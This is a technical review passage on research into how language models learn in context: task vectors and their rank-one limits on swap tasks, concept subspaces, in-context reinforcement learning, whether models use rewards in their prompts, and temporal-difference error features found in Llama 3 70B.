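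Natural text may also lack the structure that makes this geometry possible. In a Markov chain, the task and the current symbol are enough to predict the next symbol. Yan and colleagues trained another model on strings of balanced brackets hidden among random symbols, where the next bracket can depend on one much earlier. The model predicted these sequences nearly as well as possible, but its hidden states tracked the whole series of brackets and did not settle into a fixed vector for each task.

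The distinction between recall and inference might explain why single vectors work for capitals, which a language model can recall, but often fail for arbitrary rules about string length, which it has to infer. But Vicuna-7B could carry some of these rules in one vector, so the distinction cannot explain every case. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to know which tasks were absent from a model's training data. They could check this for a model such as OLMo, whose training data is public.

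## Mathematical limits on what one vector can encode

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, enough to store a short list of word pairs. If one vector cannot carry a particular task, the reason is probably how the later layers use it. Dong and colleagues analyzed a simplified transformer and found that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the real ones, so it fails on rules that need more than one demonstration. They then looked for this failure in language models.

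### How a task vector forms in a linear transformer

The tasks are regression problems of the form y = Wx, where x and y are lists of d numbers and the matrix W is new in every prompt. The transformer has no MLPs, and its attention is linear, which means that it skips the step that makes attention weights positive and sum to one. Each demonstration takes up three tokens, for the input, the arrow and the output:

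(x, 0)  (0, 0)  (0, y)

One half of each token's state is for inputs and the other is for outputs. The arrow tokens start empty, and the model writes its prediction into the output half of an empty token at the end of the prompt.

Dong and colleagues proved that the training loss has nearly flat points at which the first layer does two things. It joins each x to its y, and it fills each arrow with a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Leaving out two constants, this sum is

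task vector = (β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ)

The later layers then run a form of gradient descent on the joined pairs. Training may not end at such a point, so the theorem does not guarantee that a trained model forms task vectors. Dong and colleagues trained small models whose learned weights closely matched the predicted structure, but they had fixed the form of most other weights in advance.

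The small models reached the same error with or without arrows in the prompt, so these vectors did not make them more accurate. A further proof shows that the vectors become useful as backup copies if training randomly deletes tokens. Dong and colleagues suggest that position codes and normalisation create a similar need in real models, but this is speculative.

Inserting the vector into a prompt with only a query gives the remaining layers one complete demonstration. The published version of the paper calls this idea "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations". In the small models, an inserted vector performed much like one real example, but the test used only rules simple enough for one example to convey.

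### Why one demonstration cannot teach a swap

Linear attention estimates W by adding up one term for each demonstration:

W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a matrix formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. It has rank one, so it sends every input to a multiple of the same output, here y.

Suppose that there are two words, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the rule is to swap them. The two demonstrations give

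```
 a → b         b → a         sum

| 0  0 |      | 0  1 |      | 0  1 |
| 1  0 |  +   | 0  0 |  =   | 1  0 |
```

The sum sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), so it is exactly the swap. A task vector, however, blends the demonstrations before the model forms the outer product. With equal weights, the input half is a + b = (1, 1) and the output half is b + a = (1, 1). With weights of 2 and 1, the halves are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The resulting matrices are

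```
equal weights    weights 2 and 1

   | 1  1 |          | 2  1 |
   | 1  1 |          | 4  2 |
```

The first matrix sends both words to (1, 1), a tie. The second sends a to (2, 4) and b to (1, 2), so the model answers b to both and is right half the time. Adding another vector with the opposite weights would fix this. The sum of its matrix and the second matrix has rows (4, 5) and (5, 4), which gives the right answer for both words.

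Weights of 1 and −1 would also rank the right answer first for this one pair, but not for a longer list of pairs. The formal result concerns exact answers. If a rank-one W sends x to y and y back to x, both are multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice to x returns x, so c² = 1, and y is either x or −x. Dong and colleagues therefore expected task vectors to fail on swaps, except for copying (y = x) and perhaps antonyms, if opposite words have roughly opposite representations.

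The rank-one update of Dherin and colleagues sounds similar but does not impose this limit. Their equivalence applies to full prompts, and the update differs for each query, so together the updates can carry out a swap.

### Swap tasks in language models

To test the prediction, Dong and colleagues combined eight tasks with their inverses. A prompt might read "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", and each input still has only one right answer. The table shows some of LLaMA 7B's accuracies when it is given ten demonstrations and when it is given a task vector extracted from such a prompt.

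| Task | Forward: prompt | Forward: vector | Reverse: prompt | Reverse: vector | Both ways: prompt | Both ways: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present to past | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
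| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | 0.89 | 0.83 | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

On the case task, the vector usually produced the right letter but did not determine its case, as in the example with weights of 2 and 1. The full prompts were also less accurate on most combined tasks, so part of the drop is not due to the vectors. But the vectors recovered only 51 to 67% of the prompts' accuracy on the eight combined tasks, compared with at least 69% on each single-direction task.

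Another possible explanation is that the vector depends on whether the dummy query is uppercase or lowercase, since it comes from the arrow after that query. If the arrow's state already encodes "make this one uppercase", it will suit about half of the test queries, whatever its rank. Scoring queries in the same case as the dummy separately from the rest would test this.

Using several vectors did not remove the failure. Dong and colleagues gave LLaMA 13B prompts with one to four real demonstrations and replaced the state of every arrow with a vector from a separate prompt. Accuracy on the swap tasks was only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher than when they replaced the state of the last arrow alone. With four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with five. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 57.9%, 59.4% and 60.3%.

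Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to causal attention. Their analysis lets every arrow token attend to the whole prompt, but in a language model only the last one can, so the model relies mostly on that one. This is plausible, but the rank-one explanation still lacks the support that a large gain would have given it.

### A limit that would rule out too much

If the rank-one limit applied literally to word representations, task vectors would fail on ordinary tasks too. Every output would be a multiple of one vector, so only two words could ever rank first, one for each sign of the multiple. Even copying would fail, because a rank-one matrix can copy one word but not two unrelated ones. Yet LLaMA 7B capitalises letters with 91% accuracy using a single task vector. The model's weights must supply most of the mapping from word to word, and the vector seems to select it. The calculation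 is therefore more useful for explaining why swaps might be hard than for determining exactly what a language model can do with one vector.

Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, takes the limit to cover even one-way changes of word form. But in GPT-2-large (about 800 million parameters), one trained vector per task scored between 45% and 82% on held-out words across eight such changes, far too high for a vector that allows only two answers. Antonyms, which the theory is supposed to exempt, scored lowest, at 42%. Jhingran also trained a small network that adjusted the vector to each query. It beat the fixed vectors on seven of the nine tasks, reaching 83% instead of 57% on "-ing" forms, but scored only 30% on antonyms. The gains from adjusting to the query are consistent with a limit on fixed vectors, but Jhingran tested each direction separately and so did not test swaps.

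### Adding a task vector to the query

In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed a model in which the query contributes more to the answer. They built on evidence that language models answer some factual questions by adding a task vector to the query's representation.

They assume that each task has its own direction a, at right angles to those of all other tasks, and that a second direction b separates its two possible answers. Apart from noise, a query word is 0.1a + b or 0.1a − b, and its answer is a + b or a − b. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), we could represent the words for a capitals task like this:

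| Country | Country plus a | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| China (0.1, 1) | (1.1, 1) | Beijing (1, 1) |
| Japan (0.1, −1) | (1.1, −1) | Tokyo (1, −1) |

The sum points closest to the right capital in both rows. One vector is enough because the residual stream preserves the country's identity. In Dong and colleagues' model, the output half of the last token starts empty, so the answer has to come entirely from the demonstration. Simple addition cannot perform a swap either, since adding the vector a to Beijing gives (2, 1), which is even further from China. Todd and colleagues had already rejected addition for antonyms for this reason.

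Bu and colleagues proved their results for a one-layer transformer with ordinary attention, a residual stream and normalisation, assuming little noise and enough dimensions and training data. When trained on question-and-answer sentences, the model learns to retrieve *a* and little else, and its error on prompts with demonstrations can become arbitrarily small. When trained on demonstrations, it also picks up *b*, which interferes with the addition and keeps the error above a fixed level. In a simulation with two tasks, the error fell to zero after training on question-and-answer sentences but stayed at about 0.2 after training on demonstrations. Yang, Lin and colleagues obtained usable task vectors from small transformers trained only on demonstrations, so the result for demonstrations depends heavily on the assumed data.

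The evidence from a language model is slight. In plots of GPT-2-medium's representations, answers lie roughly at the sum of the query and the task vector for tasks about capitals and the origins of symbolic creatures. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some factual tasks with one-token answers.

### Tasks that vary in only a few directions

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, asked how many numbers a model needs to identify a task within a related family. They assume that y = w·x, where the output y is a single number and the d weights in w depend on a much shorter list β of r numbers:

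w = Uβ

The matrix U is the same for every task, and its columns span a space called the concept subspace. The analysis replaces the transformer with ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear rule while keeping its weights small. The ridge prediction provably splits into a regression on the r relevant coordinates and a leakage term from irrelevant directions. The error in estimating β depends on r rather than d and shrinks with more demonstrations. Leakage stays small if the relevant and irrelevant parts of the inputs are nearly uncorrelated.

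This theory is consistent with the rank-one limit. When the output is a single number, W has only one row, so its rank cannot exceed one. A few coordinates might also be enough to identify a swap rule even if the later layers could not carry it out. Yan and colleagues prove a different limit, which applies to sets of vectors. If small changes in the hidden state have only small effects on the prediction, and new tasks can vary in many more ways than the known task vectors span, then accurate predictions require hidden states outside that span.

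Tang and colleagues say that their theorem does not prove how transformers work. To look for a concept subspace in language models, they used 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. They found the directions near the end of each model that varied most closely with the answers. They then patched only those directions from a run with consistent demonstrations into a baseline run on the same query.

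| Model and task | Directions patched | Baseline accuracy | Those directions patched | All other directions patched | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, factual relations | 73 of 4,096 | 40.0% | 60.5% | 40.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual relations | 45 of 3,584 | 32.5% | 53.0% | 21.0% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, French or Spanish output | 92 of 4,096 | about 0% | 29.6% | 0.7% | 40.5% |

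The patch may have carried the answer instead of the task. In Llama-3-8B, it was at layer 30 of 32, where Luo and colleagues' results suggest the model represents the answer, and both runs used the same query. Patching random subspaces or subspaces from unrelated relations had almost no effect, but those subspaces might not contain the answer either. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by extracting the vector with a different query.

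Directions outside the subspace also carry some information about the task. In another test, Tang and colleagues took the change that demonstrations made to the hidden state and added only the part outside the subspace to a zero-shot run. Accuracy rose from 39% with one demonstration to 58% with twelve, compared with about 66% for the part inside the subspace.

### Where real models depart from the theory

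Most of Dong and colleagues' assumptions do not hold for language models. Language models have MLPs and softmax attention, their tokens cannot attend to later ones, and their states are not neatly divided into input and output halves. Prompts need not consist of inputs, arrows and outputs, and function vectors still had some effect in GPT-J with other formats. Dong and colleagues relax two assumptions. They show that, for prompts without arrows, an extra layer can rebuild the joined pairs when inputs and outputs share the same dimensions. They also show that a second attention head and a wider state can replace the empty token at the end.

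Some measurements suggest that this blending also occurs in language models. Dong and colleagues found that, in one language model, the last arrow draws on all the demonstrations' answers just before the layer where inserting a vector works best. Changing a later demonstration also altered the vector more than changing an earlier one, as their theory predicts for models that attend only backwards. The output half of a blended vector would explain why some task vectors decode into possible answers, but not why others decode into descriptions of the task or fragments.

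Swaps, such as mapping "go" to "went" and "went" to "go", can also be expected to cause trouble for a reason that does not involve linear attention. Yang and colleagues found that trained vectors pass through the later layers in a largely linear way. If so, a vector changes the scores of possible answers by roughly the same amount for every query. A vector that raises "went" relative to "go" helps when the query is "go" and hurts about as much when the query is "went". Both answers can be right only if, averaged over the two queries, the model without the vector already prefers the form that differs from the query.

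The linear description is only approximate, and an MLP can respond to the vector and the query in combination. A model could therefore have a single direction that makes it change the tense, whichever tense the query is in, much as one vector maps each word in an antonym pair to the other. Training a vector directly on the swap tasks would be a stricter test. If the trained vector worked, the limit would be in the vectors that models form from demonstrations, not in what one vector can make a model do.

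## Learning from feedback, and whether language models use the reward

Demonstrations show a model the right answers, but an agent that learns by trial and error has only a record of its own actions and their rewards, and must work out from it what would have been better. Before looking for a task vector built from such a record, we need to know whether language models use the rewards at all.

### From demonstrations to experience

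A machine has two levers and two hidden settings. In setting 1, lever A pays a coin 80% of the time and lever B 20%. In setting 2, the odds are reversed. Pulling a lever is an action, the coin or its absence is the reward, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. Choosing between the levers is a bandit problem, which means the agent faces the same situation at every choice.

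We can add a lamp that is red or green, with the better lever depending on its colour. The colour is the state, and the policy must say how to choose a lever for each colour. If the lamp changes at random, this is a contextual bandit. If pulling a lever also changes the lamp, the agent has a sequential decision problem, in which a pull that gives no reward may still lead to a better state.

A demonstration such as "red → A" gives the right action, but a record such as "red, B, no coin" does not, because B may have been the right choice with bad luck. What the agent learns also depends on which actions it takes. If the levers pay independently and it always pulls A, it never learns about B, so it has to explore, sometimes giving up a likely reward for information. In sequential problems, it must also work out which of many earlier actions earned a reward.

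### What would count as a task vector

Here a task vector would be computed from a history of actions and rewards, and would give an agent with no history the right policy. For the lever machine, we could extract a vector after a history that points to setting 2 and insert it into a fresh run, where the agent should prefer B. But a vector that meant only "pull B next" would also pass this test. Adding the lamp makes the test better, because the vector then has to produce the right lever for each colour. A further control would keep the actions in the history and reverse the rewards. If the resulting vector gives the same policy, it reflects the agent's actions rather than what it learned from the rewards.

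Several other quantities are easy to confuse with such a vector. Suppose that both settings are equally likely and the agent pulls A once, without getting a coin:

| Quantity | Value after the pull |
|---|---|
| Belief about the task | setting 1: 0.2, setting 2: 0.8 |
| Estimated action values (expected coins) | A: 0.32, B: 0.68 |
| Error signal | −0.5 (the agent expected half a coin and got none) |
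| Policy that maximises the next reward | pull B |

The agent can derive a policy from the belief if it knows what to do in each setting. The action values rank the levers without identifying the setting. The error signal neither ranks the levers nor identifies the setting, since a failed first pull of B would also have given an error of −0.5. Temporal difference errors extend this signal to problems with several steps. A linear probe might find any of these quantities in a hidden state even if that state does not work as a task vector.

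A vector can also guide an agent without having been learned from rewards. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CB-Agent*, fitted a vector α to the choices of an expert in text-based games and simulated science tasks. At each step, a frozen language model supplies a prior weight and a list of features φ for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

log(prior weight) + α·φ

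One fixed α improved action choices across changing situations because the model recomputes φ each time. But α was optimised on correct choices and is used outside the model to score actions, so it does not meet the criterion.

### Why a belief could be enough

Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to adapt quickly to new tasks. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, treat the task w as a hidden part of the situation that stays fixed while the agent acts. After a history of states x, actions a and rewards r, the probability of each task is

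p(w | history) ∝ p(w) p(x₀ | w) Πₜ p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, w) p(rₜ | xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁, w)

For the lever machine, the state terms drop out. One failed pull of A gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for setting 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for setting 2, which become 0.2 and 0.8 when scaled to sum to one.

The formula has no term for how likely the agent was to choose each action, because an agent that doesn't know the task reveals nothing about it by choosing A. Only the result is informative. An expert knows the task, so the expert's choice is itself evidence about it. The same actions can therefore support different inferences depending on whether they come from demonstrations or experience.

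Humplik and colleagues show that the best action depends on the history only through the current state and this belief. The belief therefore contains everything a task vector would need, including the uncertainty that the agent needs to decide whether exploring is worthwhile. The result assumes the agent can see the full state. If part of the state is hidden, the agent may need to remember more than its belief about the task. Exact beliefs are impractical to compute except in the simplest problems, so Humplik and colleagues trained a network to predict the hidden task and gave its internal representation to a second network that chose the actions.

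A saved belief can go out of date as soon as the agent sees another reward. Suppose an experimenter saves the belief of 0.8 in setting 2 and writes it into the agent before every pull. The agent pulls B three times in a row and gets nothing. An agent that learned from these results would now put the probability of setting 1 at about 0.94 and switch to A, but this agent still has 0.8 for setting 2 and keeps pulling B. In a search task, it might keep returning to a place it had already found empty. A fixed snapshot can supply a policy, but the agent stops learning unless it can combine the snapshot with new evidence. An experimenter could test whether it does by inserting the vector once and checking whether later rewards change the agent's behaviour as they should.

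### Transformers trained for the purpose

Some transformers learn from rewards in context because their training requires it. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran conventional reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and saved a full record of the learning on each task. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. The actions improve over each record, so predicting them accurately requires the transformer to improve on the behaviour it has just seen.

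One test was Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent sees only its own position and receives a reward when it reaches the goal. The transformer improved over repeated attempts with its weights fixed. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour failed to learn in context in most of the environments. Learning became nearly optimal only when the context was long enough to hold two to four attempts.

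Decision-pretrained transformers start from the answer instead. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave a transformer M a record D of actions and rewards from one task, along with a separate state s, and trained it to predict the best action a* in that state:

loss = −log M(a* | s, D)

The record can come from random behaviour, but the training data must include the best action or a good substitute. On bandits with five levers, the model explored about as well as standard exploration algorithms, although it was never explicitly trained to explore. When the record is short, the model spreads its probability over all the actions that might be best, so it tries them out when its actions are sampled from these probabilities. Lee and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, this amounts to drawing a task at random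 from the belief and acting as if it were the true one. Humplik and colleagues consider such a strategy suboptimal because the best policy can also act just to gain information.

Both methods force the model to use its record of past attempts. Ordinary language model training doesn't guarantee this, and a model that predicts text could easily treat the attempts as examples to imitate.

### Language models that improve with experience

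*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turned text classification into a contextual bandit. In the Banking77 dataset, each state is a bank customer's message, and the action is one of 77 labels, such as "declined transfer". The model guesses a label, receives feedback on whether the label was correct, and then gets a different message. The prompt does not list the possible labels.

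When the prompt contained every past guess and its feedback, the models learned little or nothing. They learned much more when the prompt kept only the correct guesses and the models' choices were made more random. One way to add randomness was to include each correct guess with a probability of 10%, so that every prompt had a different selection. This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 6.2% to 72.2% on Banking77. With as many correct demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, it reached 86.2%.

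Monea and colleagues also changed the feedback. The table shows the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B when each prompt contained a random selection of past guesses. CLINC150 is a similar dataset with 150 labels.

| Past guesses in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Right and wrong, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Right and wrong, reversed feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
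| Right and wrong, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Wrong only | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| Right only | 66.0% | 81.4% |

Accuracy is 17.6 and 13.4 percentage points higher with true feedback than with reversed feedback, so the model seems to use the feedback. Part of the gap may build up over time, because a model that guesses better also has better guesses in its later prompts. Accuracy also rose by about 14 points in these runs without any feedback, although Monea and colleagues call the gains without rewards negligible.

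Dropping the wrong guesses, which the experimenters' program does rather than the model, adds another 20 to 23 points. Every remaining guess then has the same "correct" feedback, so the feedback no longer distinguishes between guesses. The prompt has become a set of demonstrations, although the model had to find the right answers itself. Monea and colleagues similarly attribute the strong results to exploration and filtering combined with ordinary in-context learning.

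In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt the same problem repeatedly, with all earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played the game and also scored each step by whether 24 could still be reached. The instructions alternated between trying something completely different and aiming for a higher reward. After 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% for independent attempts. Two methods in which the model writes comments on its own work reached 44% and 47%.

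To test whether the rewards contributed to this gain, Song and colleagues set them all to zero, which lowered performance. Asking for different attempts without showing rewards was also clearly worse than the full method, so variety alone does not explain the gain.

In another test, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers, given only their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised the abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording the attempt contained. After 200 rounds the score reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44. This suggests that the model learned from the reward, but longer attempts could also score higher because the measure does not penalise extra words, and the comparison did not include the same prompts with the rewards removed.

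Song and colleagues also gave past responses random scores of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention Qwen3-32B gave each response. Of 2,048 attention heads, 597 showed a statistically significant relationship with the score, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of those 597 heads, 249 attended more to high-scoring responses and 348 more to low-scoring ones. The scores affect the computation, but the test does not show that these heads improve the next response.

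### Reversing, randomising and removing rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) focused on the rewards themselves in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, and ScienceWorld, a text game where the player does simple science experiments. The prompt contained earlier attempts at the same problem, with rewards that were true, reversed, random or missing.

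When Qwen-3.5-9B built up its own record, it did better on all three benchmarks than it did in independent attempts, whichever rewards it saw. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones. It did not do clearly better with true rewards than with random or missing ones, although a modest advantage remains possible. On HumanEval+, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between true and random rewards ran from −6.4 to +7.5 percentage points.

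In that experiment the attempts themselves could differ between conditions. Kwon and colleagues therefore fixed five attempts for each problem and changed only the rewards. They tested six models on 60 programming problems, which gave 360 pairs of model and problem:

| Category | Definition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-sensitive | True rewards beat independent attempts, random rewards and reversed rewards | 14 |
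| Reward-agnostic | True rewards beat independent attempts, but random or reversed rewards did at least as well | 133 |
| No improvement | True rewards did not beat independent attempts | 213 |

The stronger models improved on more problems, but no model was reward-sensitive on more than two of the 30 problems in either set.

If the rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still come out ahead of the other two conditions in at least a third of the 147 improved pairs, or about 49. The actual count of 14 suggests that many scores were tied, and the definitions count a tie as reward-agnostic. Some ties may come from problems so easy that the model reaches the same score under every condition, and those pairs could not have revealed any sensitivity to the reward.

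Another analysis avoids this difficulty by measuring how readily Qwen-3.5-9B repeats an attempt it has seen. Kwon and colleagues compared the log probability per token of an attempt with and without it in the prompt. Without rewards, including the worst attempt raised its log probability by 0.416 per token. The increase was 0.360 with its true low reward attached and 0.474 with a false high reward. So the model responds to rewards in the right direction, but weakly. Kwon and colleagues put the reward's effect at about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt, based on the largest change from having no reward. The full difference between the true and false rewards is 0.114, or about 27% of the effect of showing the attempt.

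Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a larger effect, raising the rate at which the model repeated it from 3% to over 13%. Explicitly telling the model not to imitate repeated failures barely reduced copying. The model seems to treat its own past attempts somewhat like an expert's demonstrations, as if choosing an action were evidence that it was right.

Kwon and colleagues also argue that the content of the attempts matters little. On MBPP+, shuffling the lines of earlier programs or inserting syntax errors left the average score at about 0.25, whereas attempts at a different problem reduced it to 0.12. But this comparison includes no run without earlier attempts, so it can't show how much the intact programs helped.

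### How far the studies disagree

| Study | Tasks in the reward test | Feedback | Models in the reward test | Effect of wrong or missing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monea and colleagues | Labelling a new message each time | "Correct" or "wrong", in words | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 to 19 points lower |
| Song and colleagues | Repeated attempts at arithmetic, writing and ScienceWorld | Numbers, for individual steps in some tasks | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Lower |
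| Kwon and colleagues | Repeated attempts at programming and ScienceWorld | Usually one number per attempt | Six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5-mini | Little change |

Some of the disagreement probably arises because rewards differ in how much they add to what the model can already see. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the model has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. It computes 9 + 10 = 19 and then 19 − 13 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and both steps receive the top score. It then adds 6 and 4 and receives zero. The scores show exactly which step was wrong, since 4 × 6 would have given 24. When a program passes 60% of its tests, a score of 0.6 doesn't show where the mistake is, and a capable model may learn more by reading the program.

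Whether the feedback is given in words or numbers also matters. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", reversing these labels did hurt performance. Monea and colleagues gave all their feedback in words, which may help explain the larger effect they found.

The two studies that used ScienceWorld come closest to conflicting directly. Song and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini the reward after each action and found that it performed worse when every reward was set to zero. Kwon and colleagues showed two smaller open models only the total reward for each attempt and found little effect. Nobody has run the same model with both prompts, so the difference could come from the model, the detail of the rewards or the instructions. Setting every reward to zero also marks all the model's attempts as worthless, which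 differs from giving it no information.

Kwon and colleagues' results are good evidence that improvement over repeated attempts does not by itself show that a model is learning from rewards. They are much weaker evidence that language models cannot learn this way, especially because the study included no openly documented model above 9 billion parameters and none of the strongest commercial ones. Monea and colleagues' comparison of true and reversed feedback suggests that even an 8-billion-parameter model can learn from rewards to some extent.

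But that ability looks fragile when feedback is the only clue to the right label. Monea and colleagues replaced the label names with arbitrary ones, such as "label" followed by a number, so that the model could not guess a label from its meaning. When the prompt included all the guesses, right and wrong, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B learned almost nothing on any of five datasets. When it included only the correct guesses, and sampling was more random, Llama reached 45.4% accuracy on Banking77. The models could evidently use correct guesses when a program selected them, but not when they had to separate right from wrong themselves. Poor exploration may also have contributed to the failure, since a model that rarely guesses right has few correct examples to learn from.

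None of the three studies extracted a task vector. A vector from Monea and colleagues' filtered prompts would probably resemble one from ordinary demonstrations, and a vector from Kwon and colleagues' programming prompts might mostly encode earlier attempts. A better starting point would be a task where reversing the feedback reliably changes the model's behavior. One could then extract vectors from two histories with the same actions but opposite rewards, and check whether they produce opposite policies in a fresh run.

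## Value and error signals inside language models

If a model learns from rewards in its prompt, its activations should reflect both those rewards and its updated predictions of reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms keep a value for each action and use an error to correct those values. Several groups have looked for similar quantities in the hidden states of language models.

### The temporal difference error

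The value Q(s, a) is an agent's estimate of the total reward it will receive if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Suppose the action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′. The temporal difference error is then

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

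new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + αδ

Suppose an agent plays a game with two choices per episode. It picks Left and sees an apple, which earns no points, then picks Right and receives 9 points. The discount factor γ is 0.99 and the learning rate α is 0.1. The agent began with a value of 2 for Left at the start and 5 for Right at the apple, the highest-valued option there.

| Choice | Error | New value |
|---|---|---|
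| Left at the start | 0 + 0.99 × 5 − 2 = 2.95 | 2 + 0.1 × 2.95 = 2.295 |
| Right at the apple | 9 − 5 = 4 | 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4 |

The first error is positive even though the move earned no reward, because the apple is worth more than the agent expected from picking Left. The next time the agent picks Left, the apple's higher value will raise the value of Left again. A reward therefore gradually changes the values of the earlier choices that led to it.

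### A two-step game in Llama 3 70B

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a game of this kind. The first choice, Left or Right, leads to an apple or an orange and never earns points. The second choice earns points and ends the episode. The same choices always have the same results, and the prompt describes every earlier episode in words. Each of 100 runs had 30 episodes. Actions in the first seven episodes were random, which made exploration easier, and Llama chose the rest.

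Llama scored well above chance and often found the best pair of choices. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed at about chance.

To find out how Llama was choosing, Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to its choices and compared their negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2729. A myopic version with γ set to zero, which gives no basis for preferring either first move, scored 2864. A model in which Llama repeats its most frequent actions scored 5745, worse than chance. The gap between Q-learning and the myopic model is statistically significant but modest. Q-learning made the full sequence of Llama's 46 choices in a typical run about four times as likely as the myopic model did.

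They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each of Llama's 80 layers, using hidden states from the token just before each choice. The training data included games in which the rewards or the results of the first move changed halfway through, because such changes cause large errors. Some features correlated with the Q-values and others with the errors. The feature that best matched the error was in layer 34 (correlation 0.58), and its activation jumped when the game changed unexpectedly.

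A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature and the error share about a third of their variation. This figure is probably too high, because the feature was the best match among those in 80 blocks. Demircan and colleagues also averaged the error over the last four moves, partly because this window fitted the representations well.

The ablation is better evidence. Before each choice, the researchers replaced the block 34 state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with the error feature set to zero. Llama's scores fell significantly, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Its choices did not become less like Q-learning when the researchers instead set to zero the feature in that block least correlated with the error. This control rules out some general damage from the procedure, but a feature unrelated to the error may also have little to do with the game. A stricter control would switch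 off features that are just as active during the game but track something else.

In another test, Demircan and colleagues forced the feature to be strongly negative, which substantially weakened the correlations of later features with both Q-values and errors. They describe this as clamping the feature at −10 in the 2024 preprint and as multiplying it by −10 in the published version. Either way, the model would not normally produce the resulting state, because the autoencoder never gives a feature a negative strength. The weaker correlations could therefore come from general disruption as well as from the loss of an error signal.

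Google's Gemma-2-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B had features with similar correlations, although neither played the game as well as Llama. So a model can evidently have features that correlate with the error without learning the game well. The results for these two models include no ablations.

### Predicting another agent's moves

In the second task, Llama read the records of 50 Q-learning agents learning to cross a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. The agents gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for every other step. Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, but it could have learned the sequence of moves without using the rewards. Demircan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same moves and random rewards, and the predictions were worse.

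Random rewards may do harm by misleading the model, so another experiment removed the rewards altogether. This made no difference while the agents were still exploring, but it made later predictions worse by well under ten percentage points. Swapping the plus and minus signs had an even smaller effect, which suggests that the model doesn't simply treat a plus sign as good. The swapped rewards still mark the step on which the agent reached the goal, because that step has a different sign from all the others.

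A simpler strategy would be to look up what the agent did at the same position in its best episode. In the small grid, this predicts nearly the same moves as Llama. In a seven-by-seven grid with a new starting point in each episode, the look-up strategy stayed near chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves. This is good evidence that Llama does more than copy the best episode, but it does not show that Llama uses temporal difference learning.

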